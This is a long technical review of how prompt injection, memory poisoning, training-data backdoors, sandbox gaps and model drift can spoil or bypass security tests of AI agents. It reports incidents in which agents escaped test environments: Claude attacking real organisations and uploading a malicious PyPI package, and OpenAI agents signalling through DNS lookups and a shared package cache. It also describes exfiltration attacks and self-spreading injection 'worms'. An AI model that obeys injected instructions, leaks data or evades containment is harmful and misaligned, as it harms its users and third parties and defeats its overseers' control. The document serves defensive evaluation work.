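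In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of memory by removing the malicious document before the later conversation, so that the attack could continue only through a stored note. GPT-5.5 saved the false memory up to 99.8% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted far better, with 15 successes among the 200 documents meant to influence an agent's later actions. When separate software managed the memory, the full attack, from storage to changed behaviour, succeeded in 41.0% to 73.9% of the conversational tests, depending on the model. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) found that existing defences against ordinary prompt injection fail to cover attacks on memory, so they may not help much.

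The tester can prevent this by restoring the memory to a recorded starting state before each run, as with the databases behind the simulated services. If the test is about memory, the whole sequence of sessions counts as one run, and the tester resets the memory between sequences.

### Local weights and the "Silent Egress" test

A tester who runs an open-weight model locally can hash all of the model's files, including the tokenizer and chat template, and check the hashes each time the server starts. The check should also cover any adapter, a small file of extra weights loaded on top of the main ones, because an adapter can change the model's behaviour even when the hashes of the main files still match.

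In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) ran a fully local test with frozen weights. They ran the model (qwen2.5:7b, a small open model), the malicious web pages and the server that collected stolen data. In every run, the user asked the agent to summarise a page. The harness automatically added the page's title, description and text to the model's input, including a hidden instruction to send confidential data, such as an access key, to the attacker's server.

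The researchers tried 16 versions of the attack, 30 times each. The agent sent data out in 423 of the 480 runs (88.1%), and in 95% of the successful attacks its final reply looked harmless. In 120 control runs with ordinary pages, the agent never contacted the attacker's server. Because the weights and settings were the same in both groups, a change of model cannot explain the difference, and the hidden instruction is the obvious cause.

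The attack succeeded in 238 of 240 runs when the instruction called for the data in one piece, and in 185 of 240 when it called for four fragments in separate requests. The temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token, was 0.7, so the agent could respond differently to the same page even though its weights never changed.

The team also tested defences against one of the most successful versions of the attack, with 30 runs for each defence. A security policy in the system prompt cut the success rate from 100% to 66.7%. Marking the page as untrusted data made no difference by itself, but combining it with the policy lowered the rate to 56.7%. An allowlist blocked every request to the attacker's server, although the agent attempted one in every run. A few sentences in the system prompt cut the success rate by a third without changing the weights, so two laboratories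 could verify that they have the same weights and still report very different rates.

The researchers deliberately made the attack easy by putting the confidential data directly in the model's input and keeping the system prompt minimal. The 88.1% figure applies to one small model under those conditions and does not indicate how often commercial agents leak data.

### Hosted models and their version names

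A tester who uses a hosted model has no access to its weights, so cannot hash them. To establish which model ran, the tester relies on the version name and the provider's assurance about what that name means.

Some model names are designed to point to different models over time. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records an update on 24 June to `chat-latest`, a name that points to the newest fast model in ChatGPT. A tester who requested `chat-latest` on 23 June and again on 25 June could have tested two different models with the same code.

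The best-known demonstration of such drift is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, partly because the June version responded less to a request to reason step by step. Both versions are long obsolete, but the study made many developers aware that a model's behaviour could change considerably under the same product name.

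A pinned version avoids this, but a model's name doesn't always show whether it is pinned. Neither `claude-sonnet-4-5` nor `claude-sonnet-4-6` includes a date, but Anthropic changed its naming system between the two. According to its *Model IDs and versioning*, the first is an alias for the latest dated release of that model, while the second always refers to one fixed release. When a provider's reply includes the exact release that handled the request, the tester should save that as well as the name in the request.

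Anthropic promises not to change the weights or configuration behind such a name, but it can still change the surrounding infrastructure, including the software that directs requests to servers, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic. Anthropic acknowledges that these changes occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. A new classifier that blocks suspicious requests could lower the attack success rate without making the model any harder to manipulate.

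The differences can also be larger. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three infrastructure faults that degraded Claude's answers in August and early September. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs, affecting 0.8% of that model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Another sometimes inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or put obvious errors into code. The third could make the software discard the most probable token, but only for certain models and batch sizes.

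Anthropic's own evaluations missed the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. An outside tester with a few hundred runs would have had little chance of identifying it.

The misrouting would have affected agent tests unevenly. If each model call had an independent 16% risk of being misrouted, an agent making 20 calls in a run would have about a 97% chance of at least one misrouted call (1 − 0.84²⁰ ≈ 0.97). But the routing was "sticky", so after one request went to the wrong server, the follow-ups were likely to go there too. Some runs would therefore have had nearly all their calls misrouted and others none, and the results could have varied much more than a tester would expect from chance.

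Providers also withdraw old releases, after which nobody can repeat the test through the ordinary service. On 11 December 2026, OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 and o3, both of which CAISI tested on Cybench. Its policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models and at least three for specialised variants, but it may give as little as two weeks for preview models. Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated access after a shutdown.

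### Testing whether two services run the same model

A tester who doubts a provider's assurance can compare the service with a trusted copy of the model. This matters most with relays, companies that resell access to other firms' models and could save money by substituting a cheaper one.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes a test in which the same short questions are sent many times to the trusted service and the relay. For each question, the tester counts how often each service gives each answer. If the trusted service answers "blue" 70 times in 100 and the relay does so 40 times, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The tester then combines the evidence from all the questions, because two models may answer most of them alike and differ on only a few.

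A dishonest relay can evade this by recognising the test questions and sending only those to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore recommends questions that look like ordinary traffic. A relay can also take only some of its answers from another model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examined a test that compares only the text of the answers. When 20% of the answers came from another model, the test raised an alarm about 5% of the time, which was the false-alarm rate it allowed for an honest service.

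An alarm is also hard to interpret because the two services may run different models, or the same model with lower numerical precision, extra training or added instructions. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest providers choose their own temperatures, default system prompts and serving software, usually without documenting these choices, so an auditor who compares a service with a single reference set-up can mistake them for fraud. For a security test, though, any such difference deserves attention because it could change how the agent responds to an attack.

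### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical output

At temperature zero, the model always picks the token with the highest score, so the same input should give the same output. In practice it often doesn't, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes about commercial services. This happens because computers round after each addition, so the order of addition can change the last digits. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

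A server handles many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can affect the order in which it adds the numbers for each request, which can slightly change the result. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculation may be perfectly repeatable for a given batch, but the same request may land in a different batch next time. If two tokens have almost equal scores, the small difference can change which one the model picks. The model then continues from a different word, and an agent may open a different ticket. Fixing the random seed doesn't help, because no random choice is involved.

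According to a summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* on OpenAI's developer forum, 1,000 runs of one prompt on standard software produced 80 different answers. With software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the runs were slower. *LLM-42* (2026) lists evaluation runs and safety audits among the uses that need this degree of repeatability, and criticises current systems for applying it either to every request or to none.

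Other people's requests can therefore affect an agent's output, but *LLM-42* explains that the differences come from the order of the arithmetic and do not depend on what the other requests contain, so an attacker cannot steer the office agent by sending the same server a message about invoices.

Identical output is also of limited use for measuring an attack success rate, because a thousand identical runs contain no more information than one. To learn how often the agent writes to the accounts desk, a tester needs many runs at the temperature the company will use, and many different tickets.

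### Detecting an unnoticed update

Suppose the tester runs the planted ticket 200 times in March, and the agent writes to the accounts desk in 12 runs, or 6%. In April, it does so in 26 of 200 runs, or 13%. Between the two tests, the provider pointed the version name to a newer release, and nobody on the team noticed.

A standard calculation shows whether chance could plausibly explain the rise. Over both months, the agent wrote to the desk in 38 of 400 runs, a rate of 9.5%. If that rate had applied throughout, the typical chance difference between two groups of 200 would be

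√(0.095 × 0.905 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 0.029, or 2.9 percentage points.

The observed difference is 7 points, so z = 0.07 / 0.0293 ≈ 2.4. If nothing had changed, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur in about 1.7% of such comparisons. The data are consistent with a true increase of about 1 to 13 points.

This is fairly good evidence that something changed, but it doesn't show that the update was the cause. Someone may have edited the system prompt in the same month, or another fraudulent invoice may have arrived in a live mailbox. Partial substitution could also produce these figures. If 20% of the April runs used a model that fell for the ticket 41% of the time, and the rest used the March model, the expected overall rate would be 13%. To isolate the update's effect, the tester should run both releases over the same days with everything else fixed, which is possible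 only while the provider still offers the old one.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. If one fault affected a whole block of runs, 200 runs would contain less information than the formula assumes. A tester who makes 20 such comparisons should expect about one z value above 2 even if nothing has changed.

A small z value is weak evidence that the model stayed the same. If an update raised the true rate from 6% to 9%, a test with 200 runs of each version would detect the change only about one time in five. Comparing scores is therefore a poor substitute for recording the version.

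### What missing records cost

*Beyond Detection* (Xu, Zafar and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether five models could protect a user from housing scams as a conversation unfolded. The team kept careful records of some parts of the test but lost others. They wrote 300 conversations in advance and froze them, so every model received the same messages. They published hashes of the conversations, the answer key and the test protocol, and stored a hash of the input with every result. They requested two OpenAI models by general names but recorded the exact releases that the service reported.

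Two of the other models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, ran on local machines through a program called Ollama. When the researchers wrote up the study, their files did not record the Ollama version, the hardware, the quantization (the reduced numerical precision that lets a model fit on a smaller machine) or the versions of the software packages that connected to the commercial services. The researchers reported these details as unavailable rather than inferring them from the current set-up.

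The gap matters because some of the results were extreme. Qwen2.5-7B did not intervene in any of the 240 housing scams, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 intervened in 231. But in a smaller test on job-search scams, Qwen intervened in 90% of cases. If another team repeats the housing test and Qwen does intervene, they will not be able to tell whether different quantization, a newer version of Ollama or something else caused the change. They could try several combinations, but a matching score would not prove they had found the original.

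The records for the two OpenAI models are good, but OpenAI will shut down both releases on 14 January 2027, less than six months after the researchers finished their runs.

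## Which manipulation isolation stops, and which was planted beforehand

A tester who has disconnected the office agent, replaced its services with copies and recorded the hashes of its model may want to conclude that no outsider manipulated the run. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. To influence a run, an outsider needs a channel into it.
2. The boundary around the test closes every channel while the run lasts.
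3. No attacker wrote anything that was already inside when the run began.
4. The model carries no earlier manipulation.

If all four premises are true, the conclusion follows, because they rule out the only three ways an outsider could influence the agent: during the run, through something planted in the environment beforehand, or through the model's weights. The planted ticket is not an exception, because the tester wrote it and knows it is there.

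Manipulation needs a channel almost by definition, but the other claims are matters of fact. Isolation supports the claim that the boundary is closed. Freezing supports part of the claim about the model, since a run cannot change fixed weights and a hash can reveal a substituted file. Neither measure shows who wrote the material inside the environment, so the tester needs separate evidence of who wrote it.

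If each of the three factual premises has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 15%. A false premise means that somebody could have manipulated the run, but it doesn't show that anybody did. The tester then has to examine what the agent read.

### Connections that nobody noticed

Testers often believe an environment is closed because it was designed to be. In July 2026 Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 evaluation runs and found six in which Claude had targeted real organisations, the earliest in April. Willison (2026) recounts on his blog that the prompt described a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside partner had left the connection open. Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports a separate case in which a test environment inadvertently gave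 a Meta model access to real systems.

Those six runs stood out because Claude used the connection conspicuously. An agent that only read a stranger's web page would have left much less to find.

Sometimes everyone knows about a connection but nobody thinks of it as a way in. The Stack's *openai predicted hugging face attack* describes a conference talk in which OpenAI's Abhishek Bhardwaj argued for running agents in small virtual machines instead of containers. While he and his colleagues were strengthening the sandbox, the article argues, nobody paid enough attention to a vulnerable bridge across its perimeter. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, identifies the agents' only permitted route out as the package server. The account comes from Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*

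Name lookups are so routine that people forget about them. Before a computer opens a web page, it looks up the site's address on a name server. Both the query and the reply can carry text, so a filter that blocks web pages but allows every name lookup leaves a channel open in both directions. According to Green, the OpenAI agent that reached an outside chatbot in September did so through such lookups.

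The sandbox can fail too. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the security company Trail of Bits, which concluded after tests with GPT 5.6-Cyber that an off-the-shelf virtual machine cannot contain an agent with strong hacking skills. Even running the machine with a display gave the agent more to attack.

Keeping every component at one version can make this problem worse. In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) compared five sandbox products. When researchers and developers coordinated the announcement of a flaw, the developers of the underlying isolation software typically had a fix ready the same day. The products built on that software took from zero to more than 471 days to adopt fixes. A hermetic environment likewise keeps every known flaw in its components until somebody updates them.

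One of the five products used isolation software with no published security flaws. Andronchik and Lokhmakov do not count this in its favour, because nobody had continuously tested the software or published an academic study of it.

A tester therefore has to check the boundary repeatedly. Trying each tool from inside covers only the routes somebody thought of. A recorder at the outer edge of the network can catch others, because in a closed test it should record no traffic except any permitted connection to a hosted model. The tester can send out a harmless message to confirm that the recorder works. Someone other than the builder should run these checks, since the builder may repeat the assumption that left a gap.

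Someone also has to act on the results. Green writes that an OpenAI team saw an agent posting on the improvised message board in late May and did nothing. In *ai safety vs security*, Alderson quotes OpenAI's account of another alert on 27 June. According to that account, responders then worked out that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. Green says the company acted only on 4 and 5 July, when the agents' traffic crashed the server. Alderson also quotes Anthropic's admission that its reviewers had dismissed some flagged training environments as false positives, which kept flawed environments in use for too long.

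Security specialists interviewed for Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) were less surprised that agents had left their test environments than that the laboratories could not see it happening in real time. According to Insurance Journal, OpenAI now aims to alert its safety teams to concerning behaviour within 30 minutes. Such an alert could limit the harm and mark the run as spoiled, but a message can change what an agent does within seconds.

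Sourbut (2026) notes in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that attackers have occasionally breached even physically separated systems with no network connection, through ingenuity or with some help.

### Green's question about sandboxing

Green published his discussion on 30 September 2026, describing himself as mostly a referee of other people's arguments. Much of the discussion concerns basic security failures, but he also raises a problem that stronger sandboxes would not solve.

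A worm is a malicious program that copies itself from one machine to the next. Green thinks the recent incidents show the two halves of an agent worm, which are text that hijacks an agent and an agent that carries the text to another agent. OpenAI's alignment researchers had shown that models will pass on self-copying prompt injections, although Green knew of no case outside the laboratory. At OpenAI, agents in separate sandboxes had changed one another's behaviour by leaving instructions in a shared package cache. Green writes that replacing the cache with email, Slack and shared documents gives "exactly the ingredients that a worm needs".

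In a test, separate copies of each shared service would prevent this. Such separation is seldom possible in ordinary use, because a personal agent isn't much help if it cannot read or send messages. Checking the sender would not stop the text either, because a hijacked office agent could forward it from a real employee's account.

Willison republished the worm passage the next day. Others had been expecting something similar for months. *The first AI agent worm is months away, if that* (Lemmer-Webber, 2026) appeared in March, after attackers had used a compromised software package to install an agent on other people's machines.

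The dispute Green was assessing had started over the summer. Many security practitioners thought the incidents showed that the companies had neglected basic precautions. Willison quotes one of them, Thomas Ptacek, who thought an open model from 2025 could have done much the same and that people were surprised only because they assumed OpenAI had more secure sandboxes. Many AI safety researchers saw a failure of alignment, meaning a fault in the models' goals or dispositions, and they expect such failures to become more dangerous as agents learn to hide their reasoning.

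Two weeks before Green's post, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) took a position between the two camps in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They agree with the practitioners that known controls would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but they do not think old security methods will be enough as agents improve. They would put additional money into control before alignment, including research, usable tools and changes inside companies to get staff to adopt the tools. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, Schneier calls attempts at control futile and wants policy to turn to defence.

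Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is stronger for a single evaluation, because the laboratory owns the machines, decides what connects to them and can stop the run. Nobody has nearly that much control over agents in general use, and Green's worm remains a problem for those agents. Neither argument covers hostile material that the laboratory itself has brought into the test environment.

### Web copies, datasets and packages

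An attacker who posts a page in May can influence a test in October if the tester's crawler saved the page in between. Suppose one page in 10,000 contains hidden instructions for agents. A stored copy of a million pages would then contain about 100 such pages, and an agent that read 50 pages at random would have roughly a 0.5% chance of opening one.

Office agents given the same task will search for similar words and open many of the same pages, so one poisoned page about payment terms could turn up in every run. On the live web, the page's owner might have removed it after a week, but the stored copy keeps it in the test permanently. Every model faces the same text, so the comparison may look fair, but the tester is unknowingly measuring how well each model resists an attack.

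Public datasets have the same weakness. Someone who can edit a dataset before the tester downloads it could alter the documents that agents read. They could also alter the answers the scorer accepts, which would change the result without influencing any agent.

A copied code repository can contain instructions too. Willison describes a flaw, since fixed, in Snowflake's Cortex agent. When a user asked the agent to review a repository, an instruction at the bottom of the repository's README led it to download and run an attacker's program. In an offline environment the download would have failed, but an instruction to delete or rewrite local files could still have worked.

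Packages are more dangerous than web pages because they contain code. TechTalks' *Why sandboxing OpenClaw doesn’t stop data exfiltration* (2026) explains that a package may include scripts that run automatically during installation. The attacker's code can therefore run before the model receives any of the package's documentation.

Whether a copied package is safe can depend on when the tester copied it. In one of the incidents Anthropic found, Claude uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Automated scanners got it removed after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. A tester who built a local mirror during that hour could have kept the package long after PyPI deleted it.

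Attackers can also use hostile text to compromise a software package. Cline, a coding tool, used an AI agent to sort its issues, which are public reports similar to support tickets. Willison describes how an attacker could use an issue to steer that agent, poison a cache that the release process trusted, and so compromise Cline's official releases. Lemmer-Webber reports that a compromised Cline package installed another agent, OpenClaw, with full access on about 4,000 users' machines before anyone detected it. A tester who mirrored the compromised package would have copied it from its usual source.

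A stored file can do harm without containing malicious instructions for the model. The security researcher Johann Rehberger got Claude Code to unpack an archive and then run ordinary-looking code, which loaded a file from the archive in place of a standard component. He put the success rate at 80%. Willison calls this a "confused environment attack" because the model never followed a malicious instruction. Searching the stored material for suspicious instructions would not detect it.

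### Tool descriptions and configuration files

Whoever writes a tool's description can influence the agent even if the agent never uses that tool, because the description is part of the model's input. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) recounts a demonstration by the security company Invariant Labs in April 2025. A server offered agents a harmless "random fact of the day" tool, then later changed its description to include instructions about a different tool, which the user had already approved for sending WhatsApp messages. The agent then sent the user's message history to the attacker's number in what looked like a normal message.

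If a tester saves all the descriptions before the first run and uses only the saved versions, a later change on the server has no effect. But if a description was already hostile when the tester saved it, the hostile version becomes the approved one.

Configuration files raise a similar problem. SmarterArticles reports that Check Point Research found that attackers now plant such files because agents load and trust them from one session to the next. Starting every run from a fresh copy of the environment doesn't help if the original copy contains the file, because each reset restores it.

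### What a hash, a signature and a review can show

A matching hash proves only that a file has not changed. A page that was already poisoned when the tester saved it will pass every later check, so someone has to judge the material safe before recording its hash.

A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular secret key approved the file. This can stop a stranger from passing off a package as Cline's, but not an attacker who has stolen the key, or who has corrupted the release process before signing so that the genuine publisher signs a harmful file.

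Only a review checks the content itself. Reviewers can search for invisible text, instructions addressed to an AI and scripts that run during installation. But people cannot read a million pages, and a language model that reads them instead may obey the text it is supposed to find. Attackers can also target scanning software. In March 2026 the security newsletter tl;dr sec's *Sandboxing AI Agents, Trivy Compromised, Pentesting AWS' AI Pentester* reported that Trivy, a tool many developers use to look for security flaws, had been compromised.

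A tester can reduce the material that needs review. If the office agent needs only six packages, the mirror can leave out the thousands of others. The tester can also write all the tickets and emails, which gives direct evidence that no attacker did. If a language model writes the hundreds of ordinary tickets that surround the planted one, someone should check those too.

Another easy precaution is to wait a few days before adopting a new package. This would have avoided the package that Claude uploaded, which was available for only an hour. But waiting also delays security fixes, so the tester may want to make exceptions for urgent ones.

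### People inside the boundary

Network controls don't guard against manipulation by the people who write tasks, prepare data and run the test. Any of them could put a false approval among the supplier records, add a hint for one model or loosen a setting between two runs. The argument's conclusion is only about outsiders, so it could be true even if a member of staff had rigged the result.

An outsider can also get access through an employee's account or a company's suppliers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, reports that red teamers, security testers who imitate attackers, got into Anthropic's Slack through weaknesses in third-party software. An attacker with that access might be able to pose as a colleague and ask the evaluation team to add a file to the test data.

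Insiders can compromise isolation without meaning any harm. Anthropic's tests were left online because of a misunderstanding between the company and its partner, and no network attack was involved.

The remedies are mostly organisational. The team can require a second person to approve every task and every change to the data, and keep a record of who wrote what. It can also keep people with a stake in one model's score from writing or grading the tests. These steps make it harder for one person to act alone and easier to trace a change afterwards, but they do little against two people who cooperate or one who has taken over a colleague's account. Hashes help here by revealing a change made after approval, provided that whoever made it cannot also edit the list of hashes.

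### Manipulation in the training data

Developers train language models on very large collections of text, much of it from public websites where anyone can write. In a poisoning attack, someone adds documents to the training text so that the finished model behaves in a particular way. Often the change stays hidden until a certain phrase or circumstance, called a trigger, appears in the model's input.

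Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control some percentage of the training data, which would make larger collections harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025) by training models from scratch. Their poisoned documents put a trigger phrase before nonsense text. The models learned to produce nonsense when the phrase appeared and otherwise wrote normally.

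About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. If an attacker had needed to poison a constant share of the data, 250 documents in the smallest set would have meant about 10,800 in the largest (250 × 260 / 6). The researchers found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning, a later and smaller stage of training.

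Producing nonsense is a simple behaviour, so the result does not show that 250 documents could teach a model to pay a particular supplier. Leading commercial models also go through much more training afterwards, which may weaken some triggers. But given the study's result, a developer cannot rely on the volume of clean text to dilute an attack.

Suppose the office agent's model has learned to treat any invoice with a certain reference code as approved. The tester runs 3,000 ordinary tickets, none containing the code, and the agent never asks for a payment. The tester can then be 95% confident that the failure rate for similar tickets is below about 0.1% (3/3,000), but the test provides no evidence about tickets that contain the code.

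Freezing a model preserves any trigger planted in it beforehand. Comparing hashes will not reveal the trigger, because the weights have not changed. If the developer later releases a corrected model, the pinned version will still contain the flaw. Keeping the old weights does help once somebody has found the trigger, because the tester can run them again and work out which earlier results it might have affected.

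Isolation can also make such a flaw harder to find. If the trigger is a rare phrase that only the attacker would send, an offline test will never contain it, and the model will look sound. If the trigger is something ordinary, such as a date or a supplier's name, the tester's own data may contain it, and the agent would then misbehave although nothing in the transcript looked like an attack.

### Misconduct without a manipulator

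Even if all four premises are true, the office agent might still write to the accounts desk. It would then have exceeded its task without any outsider manipulating it, perhaps because it misread the request or tried too hard to be useful. Bhardwaj warned in his talk that an overzealous model might try to take control of a machine to help its user.

The summer's incidents were largely of this kind. No outsider had recruited the OpenAI agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face. In Anthropic's tests, Claude treated real organisations as part of the exercise, including one that happened to share its name with a fictional company in the task.

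A boundary limits the damage whatever the cause. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, in a passage quoted by Willison, points out that credentials that never enter the sandbox cannot leak from it, whether the cause is a user, an attacker or the model itself. However, the boundary does not change the model's tendency to misbehave, and it does not control how the agent uses the services it is allowed to access.

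CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, illustrates this with an agent that had permission to use a gym's booking system. The permission specified which part of the system the agent could call, but not whose reservation it could act on. The coalition therefore distinguishes an agent's reach from its authority. For the office agent, a gate that checks for approval from finance would limit its authority without cutting off its mail.

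A tester can check whether suspicious text caused the behaviour by repeating the runs without it. Suppose the agent writes to the accounts desk in 12 of 200 runs with the planted ticket and in 11 of 200 runs without it. The ticket then explains almost none of the behaviour, and a stronger barrier against tickets would do little to prevent it. A hidden trigger is much harder to distinguish from misconduct the model began by itself, because in both cases the tester may find no hostile instruction to remove. Sourbut describes the science of why AI systems go wrong as underdeveloped, so a tester will not always be able to identify the cause.

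| Attack | When it enters | Measure that stops it | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| New text on a live web page | During the run | Offline environment | Text already in the stored copy |
| False ticket in a live queue | Before or during the run | Simulated ticket service | Hostile tickets the tester copied into it |
| Text that arrives through a forgotten connection | During the run | Checks from inside and a recorder at the network's edge | Routes that the checks missed |
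| Message from another agent | Earlier or concurrent run | Separate services and a full reset for each run | Any server the runs still share |
| Hidden instruction in a saved page or dataset | Before the run | Review before the tester records the hash | Whatever the reviewers missed, preserved in every run |
| Malicious package | Before the run | Small mirror, waiting period, review | Harmful code in an approved version |
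| Changed tool description | Between approval and use | Saved description with a hash | A description that was hostile when saved |
| False note in the agent's memory | Earlier session | Reset to a recorded clean state | Notes that were already in that state |
| Task or data altered by an insider | Before or between runs | Second reviewer, record of authorship, protected hashes | Staff who cooperate, stolen accounts |
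| Replacement of the model | Between runs | Frozen weights with a hash | Reliance on the provider's word for hosted models |
| Poisoned training data | Before the model's release | None of the three measures; only the developer can screen the data | A trigger that no test contains |

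## Whether results from a closed test hold in live use

Good evidence that no outsider manipulated the office agent during a test does not show that the agent will resist manipulation once the company connects it to real mail, chat and tickets.

A closed test keeps out text from strangers, so the agent never has to resist instructions in it. Unless the tester plants attacks, an agent that would obey all such instructions would score as well as one that would ignore them. Planted attacks test resistance only to those attacks, through the channels and harness used in the test, and all three can change when the company puts the agent into live use.

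When an agent fails a closed test, the result is better evidence about live use than when it passes. If a planted ticket gets the agent to write to the accounts desk in a sealed test, the agent has a weakness that someone outside may also find. An agent that resists 50 planted tickets may still be manipulated by the next one.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed attack is text written before the test and sent unchanged to every agent. Testers like fixed attacks because two models can face exactly the same ones. Real attackers can use adaptive attacks, revising the text as they see how the agent responds.

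In January 2025 CAISI reported tests of an agent in AgentDojo, an open-source framework from ETH Zurich that simulates office work, travel booking, Slack and banking. The agent ran on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now long obsolete, that resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor. Testers from CAISI and UK AISI developed new attacks using some of the office tasks, then tried them on office tasks they had set aside. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about an agent's environment.

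*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) applied the same kind of trial to 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. An attacker proposed some texts, tried them on the defended system and used the ones that came closest to succeeding to write the next batch. Programs did this for some defences, and more than 500 people took part in an online competition. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. On a subset of scenarios that both programs and people attacked, automated search succeeded in 69% and the people, taken together, succeeded in all of them.

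These rates describe a determined attacker with plenty of computing power who, in the tests of detection software, could also see the detector's confidence score. Newer models do better, but tests with fixed attacks still make them look more secure than they are. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against defences that had looked strongest on a fixed benchmark. *AutoDojo* (2026) describes a test of DeepSeek-v4-Pro behind a detector called PIGuard, in which no fixed attack got through but generated attacks did. The detector also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 89.5% to 54.4%.

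*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports the largest recent test of this kind. The team built 100 scenarios with simulated tools. In one, the user wants to book a tutoring session and the attacker wants the user's agent to record some health readings. The attacker was a group of 16 agents that shared notes and their best attempts, with 320 tries per scenario.

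Three Gemini Flash models each played the attacker against Gemini 4 Argon, and none succeeded in any of the 100 scenarios within 150 tries. A second set of results in the paper puts Gemini 4 Argon's resistance to one of the Flash models at 99.1%. When Gemini 4 Argon itself played the attacker, it succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 tries and in 34 by the end. A tester who had stopped after the Flash models would have reported near-perfect resistance for the same model with the same settings.

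| Study | System under attack | Success of fixed or weaker attacks | Success of adaptive or stronger attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% | 81% |
| Nasr and colleagues | Prompt that marks trusted text | About 1% | Above 95% |
| Nasr and colleagues | Model trained to resist injections | 2% | 96% |
| *AutoDojo* | DeepSeek-v4-Pro with a detector | 0.0% | 8.2% |
| Kurakin and colleagues | Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% in 150 tries, 34% in 320 |

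The studies count success differently, so the figures are mainly useful for comparison within a row. The Gemini figures also exclude the protections that Google runs outside the model. The attacker's goals were harmless, and a model might refuse a request involving a payment even if it would accept one involving a health reading.

An attack can also fail because the attacker is weak. *RAISED* (2026) tried an adaptive attack on its own defence, but the attack method received no signal to tell better attempts from worse ones, so the paper does not count the result as evidence of robustness. In *MetaPI* (2026), a GPT model did badly as an attacker because it refused to write the attacks.

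*MetaPI* also lists Kimi K3 among the more robust models, with attacks succeeding somewhat more than 20% of the time. Against the strongest attacker in the Google DeepMind study, Kimi K3 resisted the attacks in one of 100 scenarios. Someone choosing a model for the office agent would reach quite different conclusions from the two tests.

### Two tests that mislead

Such disagreements arise partly because a test usually delivers its attacks through a single channel. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models identical hostile text, either in a tool's output or in its description, and kept everything else the same.

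Moving the attack text from tool output to descriptions made the safer model the less safe one in 35 of the 78 possible pairs of models (44.9%). Attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time through tool output and 74.6% through descriptions. For GPT-4.1 the rates were 54.9% and 6.8%. However, the median model was only 1.4 percentage points more vulnerable through its worse channel than through tool output, and two models account for most of the average difference. The study also used one main attack text, so another text might produce a different pattern.

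This matters particularly for hermetic tests, because saved tool descriptions close a channel that is open in live use, and nobody will have tested the agent on it. Testers can fix this by planting attacks in the descriptions too, which need not take much extra testing. Sakib and colleagues tried five attacks through both channels, then tested only the weaker channel, and recovered about 73% of the risk that a test of tool output alone had missed.

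A defence can look better than it is for the same reason. On a smaller set of tasks, repeating the user's request after the untrusted text reduced the success rate of attacks through tool output from 18.1% to 10.4%, but the rate for attacks through descriptions rose from 51.1% to 54.6%.

In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested 15 detectors, small models that screen tool output before the agent reads it. Liu set each detector to raise a false alarm on 1% of harmless outputs and counted the injections it caught. One of them, PIGuard, caught 95.1% of injections on BIPIA, a benchmark of attacks hidden in emails, tables and code, but 2.1% on AgentDojo.

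PIGuard's training data explains the gap. It included 1,116 BIPIA inputs that closely resembled the attacks in Liu's test, though not the attacks themselves. Training on an attack's wording did not help by itself. PIGuard's training data also included most of the attacks in another collection, as short prompts. When Liu put that collection inside tool output, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks it had been trained on and 55.8% of the others. Liu found no shared data between the two agent benchmarks and the detector that did best on both, but its developers had trained it on text that looked like tool output.

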